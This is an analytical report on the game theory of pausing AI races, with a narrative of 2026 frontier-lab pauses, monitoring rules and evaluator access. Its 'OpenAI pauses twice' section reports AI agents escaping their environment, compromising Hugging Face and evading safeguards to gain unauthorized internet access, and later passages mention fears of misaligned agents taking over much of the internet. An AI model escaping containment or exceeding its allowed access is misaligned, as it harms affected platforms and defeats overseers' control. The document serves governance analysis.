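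Verification was an obstacle too. The Soviet Union refused inspections on its territory, and Khrushchev compared an inspector who promised not to spy with a mouse that promised not to take the cheese. Satellites later let each side count the other's missiles from space, and the main dispute in the talks that led to the 1972 arms limitation agreements was over which missiles to count and how many each side could have. Fearon warns against concluding from such talks that enforcement is rarely a problem. Governments seldom negotiate seriously over deals they could not enforce, so those cases are missing from the record.

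### When one country expects to grow stronger

Even countries that agree on what is fair today may doubt that the terms will last. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows how this doubt can lead to war between states that know each other's strength exactly.

Suppose countries A and B divide benefits worth 1 a year. A war would permanently destroy 20% of the benefits and give the rest to the winner. A would have a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 70% chance in any later year. With a discount factor of 0.9, the benefits are worth 10 in total, so B can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6 from fighting now. If B waits, A could expect an average of 0.56 a year from fighting later and would accept no less. B could then get at most the whole benefit this year and 0.44 in each later year, which is worth only 4.96, so it fights now.

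Both countries would be better off if A could promise B more than 0.44 a year, but B knows that A would break that promise once it was stronger. If A's chance of winning rose only to 50%, waiting could be worth up to 6.4 to B, and the two could reach a deal. In general, Powell finds that bargaining must fail when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the countries would save by not fighting.

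Patience makes this problem worse. With a discount factor of only 0.5, B could get at most 1.44 by waiting, compared with 1.12 by fighting, so peace is possible even if A's chance of winning rises to 70%. Tingley likewise finds that a player that expects to lose bargaining strength has more reason to fight the more it values the future.

Powell's argument covers coups and civil wars as well as wars between states. In an AI race, the country that expected to fall behind might attack its rival's data centers, or abandon a pause while it still had a chance of winning. A pact that allowed one country to build AGI first could create the kind of sudden shift in power that makes later promises worthless.

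Gradual shifts are less dangerous. Powell discusses an earlier model by Fearon in which two states bargain over territory that is a source of military power. If each small transfer changes the balance of power only slightly, one state keeps making concessions and the two states never fight. This suggests that countries could trade chips or technical knowledge more safely in small steps than in a single transfer that decided the race.

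### Knowledge in return for restraint

Stafford and Trager propose a pact to keep the gap in AI knowledge between two countries constant. In their model, the countries start with different amounts of knowledge. In each period, either can fund research, which may produce a discovery but may also cause an accident that harms both. A country reaches transformative AI (TAI) once its knowledge hits an unknown level. TAI benefits the winner and harms the loser in every later period. Ordinary discoveries are useful too, especially those the other country lacks.

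Under the pact, the laggard stops its research, and the leader gives it one older discovery for every new one the leader makes. If the leader stops sharing or the laggard resumes research, both countries return to racing permanently. The leader gains because it is certain to reach TAI first and no longer risks harm from the laggard's accidents. The laggard gets a growing stock of tested technology without paying for the research or repeating the leader's mistakes.

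The pact enforces itself because the laggard never falls further behind, so its threat to resume the race stays credible. Paying the laggard to stay out would often fail for lack of such a threat. If the leader paid once, the laggard could take the money and keep racing. If it paid in installments, the gap would grow until the laggard had no real chance in a race, and the leader would then stop paying. Because the laggard can foresee this, the deal could fail even before the gap grew that large. Stafford and Trager find that payments can still sometimes work, for example if discoveries are so rare that the leader would go on paying for a long time.

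In one example, a state that does research has a 40% chance of a discovery in each period, and each advance beyond the leader's current level has a 10% chance of producing TAI. In an open race, a laggard would win about 35% of the time from one discovery behind, 24% from two behind and 17% from three behind. The pact works only when the gap is two, because a laggard one discovery behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, and a leader three or more ahead is too confident of winning to share its knowledge.

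Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect. It arises when ordinary AI is so profitable that even a distant laggard would keep doing research. If ordinary AI is less profitable, a laggard far enough behind may drop out even without a pact. The leader may also be willing to share with a laggard that is very far behind if the laggard's accidents would be harmful enough.

The pact can be easier to sustain when losing the race does more harm. In the example, losing lowers a country's payoff by 4 per period. If it lowered the payoff by only 1, the laggard would accept the pact whatever the size of the gap, but the leader would always refuse to share. A larger loss gives the leader a stronger reason to keep its rival out of the race.

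The pact can sometimes survive if one side cannot monitor the other. A laggard that could do research in secret may still prefer to receive the leader's knowledge if TAI is probably far off or accidents would do serious harm. If the leader can hide its discoveries, the two sides can agree that the leader will share one discovery at fixed intervals. An unlucky leader might then run out of discoveries to share, and the laggard would resume the race because it could not tell bad luck from cheating.

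This solution depends on neither state knowing when the race will end, so the model gives each advance the same chance of producing TAI. If both states could see that TAI was close, the leader would have less to fear from a renewed race, and the laggard would have less future sharing to lose. The pact also lets the leader reach TAI uncontested and doesn't limit how the leader uses it. A great power that expected its rival to use TAI against it might refuse the pact, no matter how much knowledge it received.

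Stafford and Trager use the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a historical parallel. Under the treaty, countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. By the end of 1966, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to ban the spread of nuclear weapons, but many other governments objected that they would get nothing in return. The superpowers then added provisions for sharing peaceful nuclear technology. Some of the objecting countries were close enough to building a bomb to be worth persuading, but far enough away that civilian technology was a sufficient reward.

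About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have them. It is uncertain how much of this restraint comes from the Non-Proliferation Treaty's exchange, in which countries forgo nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear help. American security guarantees also gave allies a reason to do without the bomb, and some studies found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to seek weapons. The historian Dane Swango disputes that the United States meant the treaty as an exchange. Five countries already had the bomb when the treaty was signed, whereas countries in an AI race would be bargaining before anyone had won.

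### A pause while computing power grows

Keeping the gap between two countries constant may not be enough if the gap becomes faster to close. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause in which a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop capability research but continue safety research. Their computing power keeps doubling every six months, so a country that secretly resumes capability research late in the pause advances faster than one that does so early.

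At the start of the pause, a follower that cheated would need 12 months to catch up with the leader. This is twice its six-month lag because 81% of its initial progress comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and it has fewer of these left to absorb as it gets closer. After a year of pausing, catching up would take 8.6 months, and after two years, 5.7 months.

The response window is the time in which the leader can still respond to a secret advance by the follower. It equals the follower's catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own program (zero in the main example). The leader could also cheat and pull further ahead, and Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond.

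In the example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1 if both race. If one country cheats and its rival does not respond in time, the cheater gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. If inspectors discover the cheating within the response window, the rival resumes racing and both get 1. A country therefore gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of discovery within the window is at least (3.2 − 2.5)/(3.2 − 1), or about 32%.

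The shorter the window, the more intensive the monitoring must be to reach 32%. With Gan's numbers, the monitoring costs each country about 10.3 divided by the length of the window in months. The pause can hold only if the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs each country no more than 1.5, which is what it gains from a pause compared with a race.

| Months into the pause | Response window | Cost of sufficient monitoring | Can the pause hold? |
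|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 | No |

The cost of monitoring reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the window has shrunk to 6.9 months. Monitoring could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. The pause would hold only until month 14.8 if the leader needed a month to restart, and only until month 10.9 if computing power doubled every three months.

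The countries could extend the pause by also agreeing to do the same amount of safety research and verifying that they do it. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, this cuts the probability of catastrophe by 32%. Cutting the 10% risk assumed in the game by that much raises the value of the pause from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating becomes less tempting and each country will pay more for monitoring, so the pause holds until month 25.5.

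If monitoring cost half as much, the pause would hold for as long as the game applies, which is until month 31.8. After that, the time left in the proposed 36-month pause would be shorter than the follower needs to catch up, so the leader would restart on schedule before a secret advance could succeed. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries could not sustain a pause even at the start.

These dates are illustrative. Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs without evidence, and the game's risks are milder than those in the simulation. With the simulated risks, a race begun at the start would end in catastrophe 80% of the time. A leader that discovered cheating early in the pause would rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart would not be credible. After 6.1 months, safety research has reduced the danger of racing enough to make the threat credible. At the original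 monitoring cost, the pause can therefore hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4.

The game also assumes that being overtaken during the pause is a serious loss in itself. In the simulation, a leader that waited the full 36 months would fall behind but still finish the takeoff first. A secret advance would then be worthwhile only if the follower could use its temporary lead before losing it.

A pause is harder to sustain between countries that are closer in AI progress. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, too quickly for a pause to hold at the original monitoring cost. Between two equal countries, a pause could hold until month 12.4 if a decisive lead took 12 months of full-speed progress, but it could not start if six months were enough.

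Stafford and Trager also find that close rivals may be unable to agree, but in their model a large lead can also prevent agreement by removing the leader's reason to share. In Gan's game, the payoffs do not depend on the size of the lead, so a longer lead only gives the leader more time to respond. If it also improved the leader's prospects in an open race, the follower would have less to gain from cooperating. When the leader's expected share of control rises from 50% to 55%, the last date moves from month 18.9 to month 10.8.

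Gan solves the game for one review date at a time, so the model is only partly a repeated game. At that date, countries decide whether to continue the pause, but they do not plan for later reviews, renew the agreement or renegotiate its terms. If both countries expected the pause to end around month 19, one might cheat at month 18 or earlier. But the prospect of renewal could help sustain the pause, because each country would have future cooperation to lose.

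Renegotiation would bring back the earlier problems. As Fearon notes, countries may return to bargaining whenever circumstances or relative power change, and some international agreements schedule such talks in advance. Each review would let the countries tighten monitoring as the response window shrank, but would also give them another chance to hold out for better terms. Long agreements avoid frequent bargaining but leave more time for the response window to shrink. The AI Futures Project proposes a pause between the United States and China from 2035 to 2040, which Gan uses as a test case.

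### Restraint without a treaty

Countries can also try to slow a race through their actions alone. George Downs and David Rocke, in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*, define tacit bargaining as an attempt to influence another state's choices through behavior instead of diplomatic exchanges. They cite a 1985 proposal by the physicist Richard Garwin. Alongside a new program of small missiles, the United States would send half its missile submarines to the Antarctic, bury half its Minuteman missile silos under 20 meters of earth and put half its strategic bombers in storage. It would then invite the Soviet Union to do something similar within six weeks, and make the cuts permanent if the Soviets did.

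Garwin's proposal combined a large, visible gesture with a short deadline, and the United States could reverse the gesture if the Soviet Union did not respond. A smaller one would be less risky, but the other side might miss it or think it insincere.

The country making the gesture also needs a rival that would rather both sides hold back than both race. It cannot tell from an arms race whether it has one because, as Downs and Rocke point out, a race requires only that each side prefer mutual escalation to reducing its arms alone. That is true even in a deadlock, where a gesture would achieve nothing.

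Even a rival willing to cooperate may cut its arms by less than the first state hoped. Downs and Rocke's simulation includes a cautious state that answers a cut with a smaller one. If both states had been adding 10 missiles a year and one reduced this to 4, a cautious rival would add 7. The first state must then decide whether 7 is a hesitant step toward cooperation or an attempt to take advantage of its restraint.

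Misperception can undo restraint even when both sides reciprocate. Suppose two countries have each slowed to 5 new missiles a year and plan to match each other, but each overestimates the other's additions by 20%. Both will add 6 the next year, then 7.2, and will be back above 10 within four years. Downs and Rocke include a perception bias in their simulation. They think assuming a smaller bias would be historically naive, and they report that a larger one makes tacit bargaining almost impossible. A country could guard against this by sometimes doing slightly less than its rival appears to have done.

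Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985), in *Arms Races and Cooperation*, compare tacit bargaining with negotiation and unilateral action. They list bluffing, poor intelligence, misinterpretation and problems of control as sources of uncertainty, and all four could be serious in AI. A government can move submarines where others will notice, but a data center that switches from training new models to serving customers may look much the same from outside. Control is a problem if a government slows its own projects while a company in its territory keeps training a stronger model. A rival government might take the company's progress as proof that the restraint was a bluff.

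A treaty can define what counts as restraint and give inspectors access, but countries still judge each other by what they do after signing. The publisher of Downs and Rocke's *Tacit Bargaining, Arms Races, and Arms Control* describes tacit bargaining as especially relevant to maintaining treaties. For example, if inspectors in Gan's pause found an unexplained training run, the other country could respond with a limited, reversible restart before deciding whether to abandon the agreement.

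## Pauses and offers of restraint among AI companies in 2026

Companies can also make gestures of restraint like the one Garwin proposed. In 2026 the leading American AI companies called for slower development, paused some of their own training and gave outside evaluators access to their work. They also kept releasing stronger AI models. The race models in earlier sections suggest asking whether each step depended on what rivals did, whether rivals could see it, whether they responded in kind, and what the company would lose by reversing it.

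### Offers that required everyone to join

In January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined. He answered "I think so", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said an enforceable agreement to slow down together would be very hard to get.

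Transformer concluded that the executives were in a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the same term in July. The executives' answers fit a stag hunt equally well, because they do not show what either company would do once it was sure its rivals had slowed down.

The companies repeated the offer in June. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported on June 4 that Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated agreement to pause or slow the development of new frontier models. A few days later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed an international organization that could slow frontier development when needed, according to The Decoder.

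On July 28, employees of the leading labs published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that it asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Mowshowitz counted 1,224 signatures in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the statement. The statement did not commit any company to slow down, but anyone could see who had signed, so it became common knowledge among the labs that many of their senior people wanted a way to slow down.

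### OpenAI pauses twice

The first step that required a sacrifice came in August, after OpenAI's AI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, on its latest models intended for release. The pause had lasted two weeks. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that the company had also paused its largest frontier run, and that its new monitoring system added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered.

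Under OpenAI's new rules, monitoring tools are supposed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, according to Fortune (2026). Staff must pause the run if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The Rundown AI noted that OpenAI's safety framework also says the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protections. This clause could deter a rival from releasing such a system if it wants OpenAI to stay careful. But OpenAI would have to judge whether the rival's protections were comparable, and a misunderstanding could set off a response that no one intended, as in Green and Porter's price wars.

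Anthropic did not follow at first, saying in August that it did not need to slow down. By September 2 it had paused some training too, according to Nolan's *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (2026). Anthropic had found similar, though less severe, incidents of its own, so its pause may not have been reciprocity, even though the timing looks like it. Two labs that discover the same danger at about the same time may both slow down even if neither cares what the other does.

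On September 3, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model so far. Within a week, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026). In *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, Kahn (2026) reported that OpenAI was explaining how AI sped up its research while Pachocki hoped the industry would slow down.

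OpenAI's second pause ran from September 20 to October 1 and covered the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that OpenAI paused because an internal model had got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized internet access. Like the August pause, it was a response to OpenAI's own incident and did not depend on what rivals did. It was also short, so competitors had little time to match it even if they had wanted to.

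### Amodei's September plan

Between the two pauses, the companies began to respond to each other publicly. On September 11, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs at a staff meeting. The next day, Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents as misaligned as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet.

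Amodei's plan had three steps:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting access like that of an employee.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to only the first step regardless of what its rivals did. Amodei said the other two depended on cooperation, and argued that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work while preserving their commercial advantage and the United States' lead.

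Altman replied the same day, saying OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). Elon Musk, the chief executive of SpaceX, which also develops AI, responded favorably too. Altman's reply is the clearest case of reciprocity in the year's record, because one company made a specific commitment and a rival promised to match it. Both commitments concerned openness, and neither company promised to slow down. Openness is a useful first step if the race resembles the pacing game at moderate hazards, where firms can sustain restraint only if they detect cheating soon enough.

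On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Its commitments are voluntary, and Gan's model predicts they will not slow the race. A company that broke them would mainly risk its standing with the government and the public. The accord also leaves out Chinese developers, whom American companies cite as a reason not to slow down alone.

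### What the release dates show

Between them, the signatories released a frontier model every few weeks that autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Release | The company's most recent public step |
|---|---|---|
| September 3 | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra | Training pause announced on August 18 |
| October 12 | Meta's Muse Wonder | Signing the accord |
| October 28 | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for selected users | Signing the accord |
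| November 9 | Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 | Admitting evaluators from METR |
| By November 17 | OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra | Training pause of September 20 to October 1 |
| November 18 | Google's Gemini 4 Neon | Signing the accord |

In *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026), the testing company Artificial Analysis counted Neon as Google's fourth model in seven weeks. Capabilities also kept rising. On an index by the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks, the record rose from GPT-6 Astra's 169 to Fable 5.2's 174 in a little over nine weeks. The earlier trend of about 14 points a year would have added about 2.6 points in that time.

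Release dates reflect restraint only after a delay, because companies begin work on a model months before they release it. If a lab postponed a training run in September, its releases might not change until 2027. The dates do show that no company held back finished models for long in response to the September appeals.

### Two proposals on one day

Anthropic took a larger step on November 30, when *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for a federal law and described what the company was already doing. Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its safeguards against misuse improved. More than 100 technical staff were moving to safety and security work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips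 to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026).

Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. Anthropic will extend the delay if its own safety and security work has not progressed enough by January, but the delay did not depend on what rivals did. Garwin would have set a deadline for others to do the same, but Anthropic did not, so a rival that ignored the gesture faced no stated consequence.

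Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei himself recommended 60 to 90 days, and attributes the difference to investors and the race. If a company trained a new frontier model every four months, a 14-day wait would keep it from using its newest model for this research about 12% of the time, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would do so 50% to 75% of the time. Adopting the longer wait alone would put a company at a much greater disadvantage, which may be why Amodei wants a law that covers every company.

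A few hours later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could rise as confidence in safety grew. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would have to agree on the limits and show that they had adequate safeguards before each increase. Unlike Anthropic's delay, this offer depended on rivals, and OpenAI did not announce a matching delay.

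To agree on a limit, companies need a common way to measure their models. A week earlier, Pachocki had suggested using perplexity, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 10 is on average as uncertain about the next word, or piece of a word, as if it were choosing among 10 equally likely options. OpenAI published its own scores over time.

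On December 4, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's scores and offered to collaborate, but doubted that perplexity could be the only measure. He argued that it misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could game it, and that it might push them towards reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at solving problems without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric* (2026) reports that Anthropic prefers to compare several measures at once.

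They disagree about how to choose a focal point. A single number has the same strengths and weaknesses as a rule based on one safety test. Several measures would capture more of a model's abilities but give each company more room to claim it was within the limit. As with the evaluators, the rivals had matched each other's disclosures before agreeing on any limit.

### What rivals can now see

Before these arrangements, outsiders depended largely on what companies chose to publish. Anthropic's reports ran to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

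Three new sources of information exist or are planned. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR had access similar to that of its employees. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each with a set scope. The four organizations publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The accord's six signatories are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

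How much these arrangements help sustain restraint depends on how quickly rivals learn about changes in the pace of research. In the pacing example with a hazard of 7% a year, restraint can last with a detection lag of up to two years, or about ten weeks if everything moves ten times as fast. At the faster pace, a yearly audit would come too late. Evaluators inside a company could notice a change within days, but a delay in publication would add to the lag. An audit of safety procedures might not cover the pace of research.

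In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. Such news could reassure rivals that they will hear if Anthropic speeds up, or it could convince them that they are falling behind and must hurry.

Some forms of restraint are easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether a company has released a new model, but a company that releases nothing may still be racing internally, as in Fudenberg and Koh's version with hidden models. A delay in pretraining slows development itself, but it is hard for outsiders to see. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and moved on to the next stage as usual. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. METR's staff might be able to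 settle the question if the delay falls within what they examine.

### Cheap talk and self-interest

When the July statement appeared, critics accused its signers of seeking regulations that would protect established companies, of virtue signaling and of naivety about China, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026). They also asked why the industry wanted Washington to stop work that companies could stop themselves. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, made the same complaint about Altman on December 1.

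The statements of January and June were cheap talk, because a company that intended to race could have made them without giving anything up. The later steps required sacrifices. OpenAI gave up training time and pays for its monitoring, and Anthropic moved senior researchers away from work on capabilities. Amodei has also pointed out that Anthropic held back its Mythos model for four months (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*). Even so, these steps are weak evidence of what a company would do close to a decisive prize. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that a fake pause now would throw away trust for little gain, but might tempt Anthropic if superintelligence were only a few months away.

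Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed a slowdown. Limits that keep every company in its current position benefit whoever is ahead. But a leader that sincerely feared a catastrophe would propose them too, so the proposal alone is not enough to establish the motive. Anthropic's own waiting period is a little more informative because it applies only to models that advance the frontier. A similar rule for the whole industry would slow the leaders and let followers catch up.

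A company can also defend staying in the race on safety grounds. Another commenter on the same post suggests that Anthropic might expect an 80% chance of a good outcome if it develops advanced AI quickly, and only 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. This is Tan's saviour premium, and it is a problem because every lab can believe that a good outcome is more likely if it develops the technology itself.

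Amodei's answer is a "race to the top", in which one company adopts a responsible practice and competition for staff and customers pushes others to copy it. He says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. If this works, a company that abandoned a safety practice would lose employees even if no rival retaliated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company leading by example also pulls its rivals into a faster race to superintelligence. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the field, but thinks Anthropic's record justifies the strategy.

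### The antitrust question

Amodei warned in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. In the United States, a company may generally copy a competitor's public restraint on its own. But if the two agree to delay their products, they risk breaking antitrust law, which forbids competitors from restricting output together. Amodei wants a US antitrust waiver so that companies can coordinate. Constantin, reporting on Altman's reply, adds that no authority in Europe could grant one.

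Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse and suggest how to structure safety talks in the meantime. Game theory partly supports their suspicion, because whatever helps labs keep to a safety limit, such as quick detection and a credible response to cheating, would also help them keep prices high or hold back useful products. The government could reduce that danger by allowing agreements only on named safety measures, or by having evaluators report whether a lab had kept to a limit without revealing its commercial plans.

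Whether companies need a waiver also depends on the game. In a stag hunt with good information, they might slow down by watching and matching each other, without an agreement that a court could examine. In a prisoner's dilemma where rivals cannot monitor each other quickly, they would need binding limits, which permission to talk would not provide. OpenAI has taken a middle position, saying in September that it would work with other frontier labs on voluntary standards "with or without government support".

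### Several explanations for the same events

A few months of events are not enough to show which equilibrium the companies are in, or whether they are in one at all. They may be building trust through small steps in a stag hunt, or racing in a prisoner's dilemma while making promises that require little sacrifice. They may also be responding separately to the same incidents. Commercial pressure is another possible explanation, since OpenAI was so short of computing power in September that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its most expensive plan.

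No company has yet had to choose whether to keep holding back after seeing a rival do so, the choice that would best separate these explanations. In an interview reported on December 7, Pachocki said that the labs wanted to slow down, but that a company acting alone risked handing control of the technology's future to whoever did not. Anthropic's delay will test that fear. If OpenAI or Google postponed a training run and tied the length of the delay to Anthropic's, that would be better evidence of reciprocity than anything they did in 2026. If Anthropic instead started training in January because a rival had pulled ahead, that would show its restraint had depended on its rivals after all.
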